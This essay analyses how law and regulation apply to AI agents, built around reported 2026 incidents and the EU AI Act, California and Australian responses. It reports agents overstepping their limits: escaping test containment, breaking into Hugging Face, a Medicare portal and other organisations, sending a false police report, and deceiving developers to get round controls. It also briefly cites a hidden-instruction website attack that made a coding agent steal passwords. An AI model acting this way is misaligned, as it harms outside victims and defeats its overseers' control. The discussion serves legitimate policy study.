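OpenAI could have prevented this too, since it was running the agent without the safeguards it uses on its public models. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said this had enabled OpenAI to warn New South Wales about another intrusion within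 48 hours. If OpenAI could add the alarm by October, it could probably have had one in June. Services Australia was also at fault, because it had left a flaw in an old portal.

News of the breach took 84 days to reach the Australian government and another nine to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for the first delay and the government for the second. The breach happened on 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia), and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. OpenAI waited another 30 days before emailing Services Australia, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the government's anger at the 84-day delay.

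### Anthropic's tests and a British count

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber-security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The tests were misconfigured, so the models reached real targets instead of staying in a simulation. One model released software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had set up the tests and could have checked that the models couldn't reach outside systems. The earliest breach became known about three months after it happened.

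Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar intrusions on Australian sites. Anthropic later disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

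The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 actions that nobody had approved in 122 runs with safeguards switched off. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The Institute learned of these actions because it was looking for them. A tester who deliberately removes safeguards, monitors the system and lets nothing escape has done nothing for a court to punish.

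### Why hacking laws fit badly

Laws against hacking generally punish people who meant to hack. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor has to prove three things about a person:

1. The person caused unauthorised access to restricted data.
2. The person intended to cause that access.
3. The person knew that the access was unauthorised.

In the Medicare case the first is arguable, because OpenAI's staff started the agent. The second and third are missing, as far as anyone knows. The staff had asked for research on medicines and found out about the break-in weeks later. The agent can't supply the missing intention, because the law does not treat it as a person.

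Prosecuting the company itself is not much easier. The Code attributes to a company what its employees, officers and agents do, but "agent" has its older legal meaning here, which does not include software. A court may infer a company's intention from a corporate culture that tolerated law-breaking, and a record of ignored warnings could help a prosecutor prove such a culture. But the prosecutor would still need a person whose act counts as the company's.

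The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has the same difficulty, because its main offences apply to people who access a computer "intentionally" and without authorisation. Victims can also sue under the Act, but not over negligently designed software. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore do better to sue for ordinary negligence. The false homicide report raises a similar problem, because laws against false reports usually apply to people who know the report is false.

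Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that some Australian specialists wanted OpenAI prosecuted. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story, says this is unclear.

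Ayres and Balkin warned about this loophole. Ordering a break-in is a crime, but an engineer may not be guilty of one if an agent they sent out breaks in unasked. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Still, there is good reason to require intent. Criminals often hijack ordinary people's laptops to attack others, and the owners could otherwise be guilty too.

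### What a negligence claim would look like

Negligence fits these cases better because it does not depend on intent. The Hugging Face record would give a plaintiff plenty of evidence. There had been warning signs since May, so OpenAI would find it hard to call the behaviour unforeseeable. It already had guardrails that would have detected the attack, so using them would have been little burden. OpenAI could reply that it had to turn the guardrails off to test what models can do without them. That is a good reason to let the models attempt the task, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

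A claim over the Medicare portal would be weaker. The agent was doing research, and the breach came only weeks after the first signs of trouble elsewhere in the company, so OpenAI had less reason to expect it. There is also little to compensate, so even if a claim succeeded, the damages might be less than OpenAI's legal fees. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor, and Services Australia probably lost mainly staff time, a purely financial loss that negligence law may not cover.

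A victim also can't sue without knowing who did it. Services Australia learned of the break-in only because OpenAI wrote to it. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that such notices were currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring them. This is a gap in the adaptation view as well, because even if existing liability law can decide a case, the case may never reach court if only the company responsible knows what happened.

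### Two readings of the same events

OpenAI's account supports the view that its systems chose methods nobody had ordered. The company said the models took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and it called the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend) as of security. Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems breaking into places that were off limits, so it is harder to blame one badly run laboratory.

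The other reading is that the companies ran unsafe tests and should answer for them. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," said Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, when he sued OpenAI in November. On this view, a company that lets an untested product out is at fault, regardless of any intentions the product may have had.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, told Reuters in September that reviews of the records showed systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. This appears to contradict OpenAI. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an instruction. If a developer tells an agent to pass a hacking test, and the agent hacks the wrong company in order to pass, people will disagree about whether it was obeying or choosing its own means. But it is hard to see how an instruction to research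 spending on medicines could amount to an instruction to break into a government portal.

Each reading also suits the people who offer it, though that does not make it wrong. If every developer has the same unsolved technical problem, no single developer looks especially careless. OpenAI's spokesman made that point when he complained that California had singled the company out. If the systems only do as they are told, there is less need for new law, and the Trump administration wants little of it.

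The Medicare case suggests that both views are partly right. An agent did something harmful that nobody chose, which supports the new-concepts view, but a responsible company was still easy to identify, which supports the adaptation view. Existing criminal law did not reach that company because it requires intent, not because there was no one to hold responsible. However, responsibility was easier to assign in these incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic were each both the provider and the deployer, so there was no customer to share the blame.

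### What governments did

The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, as Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for information about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation also covers METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. By early November the FTC had brought no case against either company. A federal task force that Ferguson co-chairs has also ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

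California moved faster, suing OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It seeks damages and an injunction. Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI meant its agents to break in anywhere. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had told the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, obstructed the investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

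Australia's response went furthest towards new law. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned after the Medicare breach. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 for a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has kept the review secret, so outsiders can't check how the recommendations follow from what happened. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

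The most interesting recommendation is a possible "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", in wording quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This would put the negligence test into criminal law, and a prosecutor would no longer have to find anyone who intended the break-in. Britain has had a similar offence since 2011 for companies that fail to prevent bribery on their behalf, and Australia adopted one for foreign bribery in 2024. The Australian government has so far agreed only to consider the offence for AI.

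The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for making the people in charge of very rich companies criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such companies enough. But an executive who fears prison may prefer not to look for past incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and heavy penalties for incidents found this way would discourage further searches. Probably for this reason, the review also recommended exploring protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses.

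### What evidence would separate the readings

If misconfigured tests are the whole explanation, correctly configured systems should almost never exceed their instructions. No published figure shows whether that is true. California's count of 80 incidents doesn't give a rate, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If all 80 came from one billion runs, the rate would be 1 in 12.5 million, but the UK AI Security Institute's rate was about 1 in 12. Both figures could be accurate. Most of OpenAI's runs probably gave the agent no opportunity to do harm, the company may have missed some incidents, and the Institute had switched the safeguards off.

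A better experiment would run the same model on the same tasks with and without the safeguards of a public product, and count attempts to exceed instructions separately from successes. Suppose the model made such attempts in 8% of runs either way, but the safeguards stopped every one. The model would then be choosing methods nobody told it to use, and a company that left the safeguards off would still be to blame. If the attempts disappeared once the testers gave clear instructions and properly sealed the test, the case that this is a new kind of problem would be much weaker.

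Such an experiment would have to be large. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent runs without an incident. Even that rate might be too high for agents in wide use, because a provider whose agents did a million tasks a day could have 100 incidents in that time.

Ferguson's claim would be easy to check if the companies published the instructions they gave the agents. Testers could then repeat the runs with an explicit ban on leaving the test, and an agent that broke out anyway could hardly be following its instructions.

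Investigators would also need to know how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), although the behaviour went back to May. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. As The Decoder describes the proposal, outside researchers would run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour went away. If they found that training had rewarded agents for passing tests by any means available, the break-in would be partly the result of someone's choice of reward, even though nobody chose the break-in itself.

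Independent investigation would also guard against blaming agents for things they didn't do. After outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said an unnamed contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. The explanations that emerged included a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

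Even good evidence from developers' tests would not cover the agents that customers run. If a customer's agent breaks into another company's systems while all the agent's safeguards are on, the provider can blame the customer's instructions and the customer can blame the model. To decide between them, a court would need the instructions, the records of the run and a way to reproduce it, and the provider may hold most of that evidence.

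## Whether existing regulation can be stretched to cover AI agents

A regulator can demand records that a victim may never see, and can do so before anyone is hurt. Regulation could therefore fill some of the gaps in liability law, but only if the rules cover agents. Most current rules were written before agents were in common use. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act.

### Sorting systems by purpose

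The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers nearly every agent. For this reason, Gardhouse and colleagues, who have studied how the Act treats agents, think the problem is more how well its rules suit agents than whether it covers them.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, including hiring, education, policing and the courts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, declare its accuracy, and design it so that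 people can oversee it.

An agent sold for "office work" is not high-risk by default, because office work is not on the list of high-risk uses, even though the agent could sort job applications, which is a listed use. Classification is hard even for simpler products. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% had no clear classification, though that study dates from 2023, before the law's text was final.

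In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would reverse the default for general-purpose systems, treating them as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. This would close an obvious loophole, but it would somewhat weaken the concept of a product's "intended purpose", which could then include purposes its provider says it does not intend.

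### The rules for general-purpose models

Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Every provider of such a model has to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also test for large-scale dangers and reduce them, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. These extra duties apply whatever the model is for and depend on what it can do, which the Act measures mainly by the computing power used in training.

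The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. More than a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting it. The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

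The Code deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test a model with tools attached, as part of an agent, and allow a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back. But each company largely chooses its own safeguards, and agent-specific measures, such as ways of identifying agents, are optional.

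### One office agent

Suppose a furniture company in Lyon buys an office agent from a software firm in Dublin, which built it on a model from a large American developer. The American developer is the model provider, the Dublin firm is the system provider, and the furniture company is the deployer.

| What the agent does | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Pays invoices and books meetings | The American developer's duties for the model; no high-risk duties |
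| Writes to a customer | The Dublin firm must make sure the customer can tell it is an AI system |
| Ranks job applicants because a manager asks it to | High-risk duties, but it is unclear who has them |
| Searches the web with another company's tool | None on the toolmaker as such |
| Breaks into a supplier's website to get a price list | The American developer must have assessed the risk of cyberattacks and loss of control; no high-risk duties |

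The third row is the most problematic. Under Article 25, a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. By typing one sentence to an office assistant, the manager may have made a furniture company responsible for certifying an AI hiring system. The Dublin firm would have to help by providing documents and access for testing, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from adapting its agent in this way. Under the draft guidelines, the Dublin firm might instead have been the provider of a high-risk system since the sale.

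In the last row, the furniture company and the Dublin firm decided which websites the agent could reach and which passwords it held, so they were best placed to prevent the break-in. Yet the Act's strictest rules do not apply to them, because ordering supplies is not on the list of uses those rules cover.

Redrafting the list would not fix this, because users decide the purpose after the sale, one request at a time. The concept of intended purpose does not work for agents like this one, though it still works for an agent sold to do one job, such as screening applicants.

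### What happens once the rules apply

Gardhouse and colleagues find three assumptions behind the Act: a system has clear boundaries when deployed, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and responsibility divides neatly between separate roles. They test these assumptions on high-risk agents that run on one of the most capable models, so that every layer of the Act applies, and still find gaps in five areas.

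Article 15 requires accuracy, consistency and robustness. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and officials could defend several results. Robustness is more useful, although the Act treats it mainly as backups and fail-safes. These would not have helped in Germany, where pricing programs at petrol stations raised margins at drivers' expense, because nothing had broken down. The harm came from how the programs reacted to one another.

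Most filters against misuse examine one request at a time, so they may miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps. Attackers can also take over somebody else's agent. In one case, hidden instructions on a website caused Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal a user's passwords and code. The Code of Practice gives model providers strong guidance on misuse, but deployers have no clear duty to prepare for their agents being hijacked.

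**Privacy.** EU data protection law requires an assessment before risky uses of personal data, which works if the organisation knows what data it will use and why. An agent that books a medical appointment may need the patient's history, but it may also have access to her bank statements, which it shouldn't pass on. In 2025 a start-up's agent told an outsider about a planned acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

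**Equity.** The Act encourages wide access to AI but doesn't require it. Some deployers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using a system. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that judge creditworthiness or price certain kinds of insurance. The furniture company could have its agent rank applicants without this assessment.

**Oversight.** Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand them, overrule them and stop them safely. The ability to stop an agent is of limited use once it has acted, for example by sending a payment. Deployers must assign competent staff, monitor the system and suspend it if risks appear, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that they have no clear duty to put in place the oversight measures that providers must design.

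Lawmakers could fill some of these gaps more easily than others. A short amendment could require deployers to use the oversight measures they receive, and another could extend the rights assessment to hiring. But nobody yet knows how to make a fast agent's work clear to a human supervisor in real time, so rewording Article 14 would achieve little until engineers solve that problem.

The study ends with three lessons for lawmakers elsewhere. Rules that cover only the model or system itself leave out the tools and permissions that shape what an agent does. When many companies contribute and none sees the whole, it becomes unclear who is responsible, so a central body should at least pool what they report. Regulators also need to monitor agents in use, because a report filed before sale soon goes out of date. Acting on the last two lessons would require more duties and more money within the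 present system, while acting on the first would change what the system regulates.

### Before release

The 2026 break-ins happened during developers' tests, and Article 2(8) exempts from the Act any research, testing or development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Lawmakers made this exemption because they reasonably assumed that an unreleased product couldn't hurt the public.

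The exclusion has limits that might matter. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to address risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale, and to notify the Commission when they expect a model still in training to pass the threshold for systemic risk. These duties would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. A model already on sale also doesn't become exempt because its developer is testing it again. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions" either, which could describe an agent inside Hugging Face's servers. This argument is weaker, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated.

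A court could therefore rule either way on the Hugging Face attack. An amendment would settle the matter, for example by limiting the exclusion to tests that cannot affect outsiders. That limit would keep a research exemption and give developers a strong reason to check that their tests were isolated.

### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), which may be a greater threat than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the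 software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the table rows that depend on them describe future law. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus delayed the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect in August 2026.

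The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name, and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material. In November, the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). None of these inquiries is a finding that a company broke the law.

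The Commission is preparing for investigations that may take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Staffing is a more immediate constraint. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, only some of whom work on enforcement. METR, which almost exclusively evaluates the risks of agents, had 30. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

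Enforcement is also divided. The AI Office would supervise the American developer's model, while national authorities would supervise the agent that the Dublin firm built on it. If the American company sold an office agent of its own, the AI Office would supervise both. An investigator would then find it easier to tell whether a fault lay in the model or in the permissions.

### The firm that uses the agent

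Many companies answer to a regulator for what they do, whatever tools they use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that still works when the tool is an agent. It covers four regulatory systems: the rules for online platforms, data protection law, British financial regulation and the AI Act. Microsoft, which sells agents, helped to fund the research.

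They argue that these systems assume a firm knows the risks of its own activity and can control them. With agents, the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the firm using it knows what it is used for, but neither knows both. Companies in between adapt the product and may add risks of their own. In an example from The Regulatory Review, a developer uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. These systems also assume that humans make the decisions, so that other humans can judge whether they were competent, and that a firm can explain afterwards what went wrong. But a language model can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with what caused its output.

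Rules that require a result seem to avoid these difficulties. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for using it lawfully, and choosing an agent is part of that decision. The Dutch tax authority used an older kind of system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected that defence. The same defence would probably fail for a company whose agent misused personal data.

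In practice the duty is less strict than it looks, because regulators tend to be lenient with a firm that followed their guidance and had sensible controls. Reed and colleagues therefore describe the real standard as closer to due diligence. The firm's knowledge then matters again, because whether its controls were sensible depends on which risks could have been expected. This also gives firms a reason not to monitor their agents too closely, since a bank that does so may find evidence of bias that counts against it under financial, data protection and AI rules at once.

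Platform law has a narrower problem. The EU's Digital Services Act deals with material that one user provides and another requests. If a platform's own AI tool writes a post, it is doubtful that any user provided it. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, met a similar limit when it investigated X over illegal AI-generated images. It could examine how the images spread on the platform, but not how the separate Grok service made them. A legislature could fix this with an amendment that makes companies responsible for what their own tools generate, without changing the rest of platform law.

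Under existing British financial regulation, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, which brings the supplier under direct supervision. Reed and colleagues expected such designations for major AI providers by the end of 2026. The power could help with a risk that no single bank can see, which is that agents built on the same few models may all sell at the same moment without any agreement between the banks using them. Supervisors would have to monitor the whole market in real time, probably with AI systems of their own.

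Reed and colleagues propose judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already compares self-driving cars with "careful and competent human drivers". The agent in the Medicare case clearly fails this test, since a competent researcher who was refused unpublished data would not break into a government portal. The test is less helpful for work that no human does, such as monitoring thousands of transactions a second.

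Their claim about lost control needs qualifying. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that an agent is bound by the instructions and tools people give it, so if it reads personal data it didn't need, somebody failed to restrict its access. This argument is persuasive for most office agents, and it fits Anthropic's break-ins, where a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. It is too strong as a general rule, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test meant to contain them. Still, even a firm that knows little about the model usually controls the agent's permissions. A regulator can fairly hold the firm responsible for those permissions and the provider responsible for the rest.

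Reed and colleagues conclude that the basic tools of regulation remain suitable, provided that suppliers share far more information and regulators monitor systems as they run. This is the adaptation view, though it would require a lot from regulators.

### An access ban based on nationality

Export controls restrict what may leave a country and who may receive it. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

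In June 2026 the US government applied similar reasoning to two AI models, ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The government was worried about a reported way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. It was still unclear afterwards how strong the evidence was and how anyone could have challenged the order.

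Better identity checks could prevent another shutdown on this scale. OpenAI and Anthropic already verify customers who want their most powerful cyber-security tools, and can withdraw access. Checking every user's nationality would cost more and require companies to hold a lot of sensitive data, but banks already identify their customers.

A more basic problem is that nationality is a poor guide to the danger. An American could have used the same method to get around the safeguards. Controls on recipients also assume that somebody receives the dangerous thing, but the user of a hosted model receives only its answers. An agent used by a customer in Ohio may cause harm in another country, and the Hugging Face attack involved no customer. Export control still makes sense for chips and for the files that contain a model, since nobody can recall a copy once it has left. It does not work as a way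 to govern what agents do, even if companies check customers' nationality carefully.

### Laws that regulate the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act regulates developers regardless of their models' purpose. As enacted in 2025, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they follow it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate the developer instead of the use.

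In the Lyon example, California's law would apply to the American developer whether the agent booked meetings or ranked applicants, but it would impose no duties on the Dublin firm or the furniture company. Gardhouse and colleagues see this as the weakness of the approach, because smaller companies can also build or run dangerous agents. Osmond and Jego add a technical reason, which is that an advanced model that only writes text can't act on anything, while an older, smaller one that can change a database may do real damage. State laws of this kind can therefore supplement rules on deployment but not replace them.

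They are better suited to harm during testing, because they apply to a developer before it has sold anything. Even so, California's law might not have required developers to report the 2026 break-ins. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents' behaviour arguably met that description, but copying unpublished health statistics probably did not.

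If the Medicare breach had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 26 August, 15 days after finding it and about two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law does not require a developer to tell the victim. The legislature could easily correct both faults by adding unauthorised access to other people's computers to the list of incidents and requiring developers to notify the owners.

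## What rules for AI agents would contain

Adding break-ins to California's list of reportable incidents would take one sentence. Most proposals for AI agents would go further by giving providers and deployers duties that begin before anything goes wrong.

The rules can be compared using one example. Suppose a bicycle maker in Leeds buys an agent from an American developer to order its parts. The agent reads the stock list, compares suppliers' prices, negotiates by email and places orders. The bicycle maker is the deployer and the developer is the provider.

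One principle, which Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) discuss in *Mapping AI Policy*, is to give a duty to whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The developer can correct a fault in the model once for all its customers, but only the bicycle maker knows which suppliers it deals with and how large a bad order it could survive. Most of the proposed rules therefore require something of both. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that rules become less precise the further they are from the final use. For example, if a model never logged in to unfamiliar websites, it would be safe for bicycle makers but useless to a company that tests other firms' security at their request.

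### What developers publish now

New duties would matter less if providers already took these precautions and let outsiders check. The AI Agent Index is the best evidence on whether outsiders can check. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents, using public documents and demonstrations up to 31 December 2025. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

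Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). The share with no information was 66% for agents sold to businesses, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants with tools. Developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and only three agents had documented tests by outsiders. Four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight points, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one.

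These figures measure what developers publish rather than how safe their agents are, since a developer may test carefully and publish nothing. A large customer can ask for the test results before it signs a contract, but a supplier who receives an email from somebody else's agent has no such bargaining power. The figures are also almost a year old. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers said a lot about what their agents could do and little about safety, but the two editions chose their agents differently, so they don't show a trend.

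### Identifying an agent

A 2018 California law requires automated agents to identify themselves when they deal with people online (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Agents now also deal with other computers, so newer proposals add an identity that websites can check.

In one method already in use, the provider's software uses a secret key to sign every request the agent sends. The provider publishes a matching public key, which a website can use to check the signature and confirm which product sent the request. Among the 30 agents in the Index, only ChatGPT Agent signed requests this way. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that websites could look up, while six made their traffic look like a person using the Chrome browser. For 21 agents, the Index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

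A signature of this kind identifies the product but not the customer, so a supplier would learn that an American agent had visited but nothing about the customer in Leeds. The fuller proposal works like a car's number plate, which everyone can see and an authority can trace to the owner. The provider would have to sign the agent's requests, and the deployer would have to register. Unlike a number plate, the mark would go on every action, including actions in countries where neither company has an office. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, started a group on identity for AI agents in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. But Biometric Update points out that technical standards can't determine who must follow them or what happens to those who don't.

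Websites might use an agent's identifying mark to turn it away for commercial reasons, for example because it compares prices. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025 after complaining that Perplexity's Comet browser agent didn't identify itself. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant, and so need not obey the instructions websites leave for automated crawlers. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and leave the question of when a dominant shop may refuse them to competition law.

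Criminals won't sign their requests, just as car thieves use false plates. But the mark would still have helped in the 2026 incidents, where the companies weren't trying to hide and the victims didn't know whom to ask.

### Limits on authority

Firms have long limited what their employees may sign. A junior buyer, for example, might need a manager's approval to spend more than £1,000. A rule for agents would require the deployer to write down similar limits and the provider to supply settings that enforce them. The main novelty is that software can block a payment before it happens, which makes the limit more reliable than one placed on an employee, who can exceed it and face the consequences later. But a human buyer knows without being told that an unlocked filing cabinet in a supplier's office is off limits. An agent's limits have to cover acts that nobody thought to mention, so it is safer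 to list what the agent may do than to list what is forbidden.

Some products already stop to ask for approval. In the Index, three coding agents asked before editing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked before steps such as logging in or paying. Once a user had started Comet, it carried on without asking. The software company HubSpot required approval by default, but a customer could set its agents to start automatically in the background and act without approval.

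Requiring approval for every step would create too many requests. If the bicycle maker's agent took 2,000 steps a day, a buyer who spent ten seconds on each would need more than five and a half hours to approve them all. If the agent had to ask only about new suppliers, new logins and orders above £5,000, it might make ten requests a day, and the buyer could spend five minutes on each and finish within the hour. The firm would also need a limit on the daily total, because an agent could otherwise avoid approval by splitting a £9,000 order into two of £4,500.

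### Records and incident reports

A log of what the agent did, when, and on whose instructions lets others find out what went wrong. The provider would have to build the log, and the deployer would have to keep it. British law already requires manufacturers of self-driving cars to share operating data with insurers and investigators. An agent's log could also include the text that the model produced while working out what to do, although that text doesn't always reveal what caused the action. Ten of the 30 agents in the Index showed detailed records of this kind, and six showed summaries.

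*Who Can Say No? (2026)* calls for a record of every decision that an advanced system is involved in. For a purchasing agent, this record would include customers' details, negotiating positions and passwords, which would make it worth stealing. A better rule would keep passwords out of the record, require most of the rest to be deleted after a fixed time, and let outsiders see it only after an incident.

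Whether an incident must be reported depends heavily on how the law defines it. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure and "serious harm to property" seems to mean damage to physical objects. The European Commission has tried to fix this gap through guidelines. Amending the Act to list break-ins regardless of the damage would also work, and California's law needs the same amendment.

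Reports also have to reach the right people. American securities rules make listed companies tell investors about serious cyber-attacks, and *The AI incident disclosure shadow* raises the possibility of similar disclosure for AI incidents. But investors are seldom the victims. Australia's plan, described in ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), is better in this respect because AI companies would have to tell both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security and intelligence agency.

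Broad definitions could overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports. If the bicycle maker's agent tries an expired password on the firm's own account, nobody outside the firm needs to know. Limiting the duty to report to incidents involving somebody else's systems would remove most such cases. Near misses are useful for research, and companies could report those in monthly batches.

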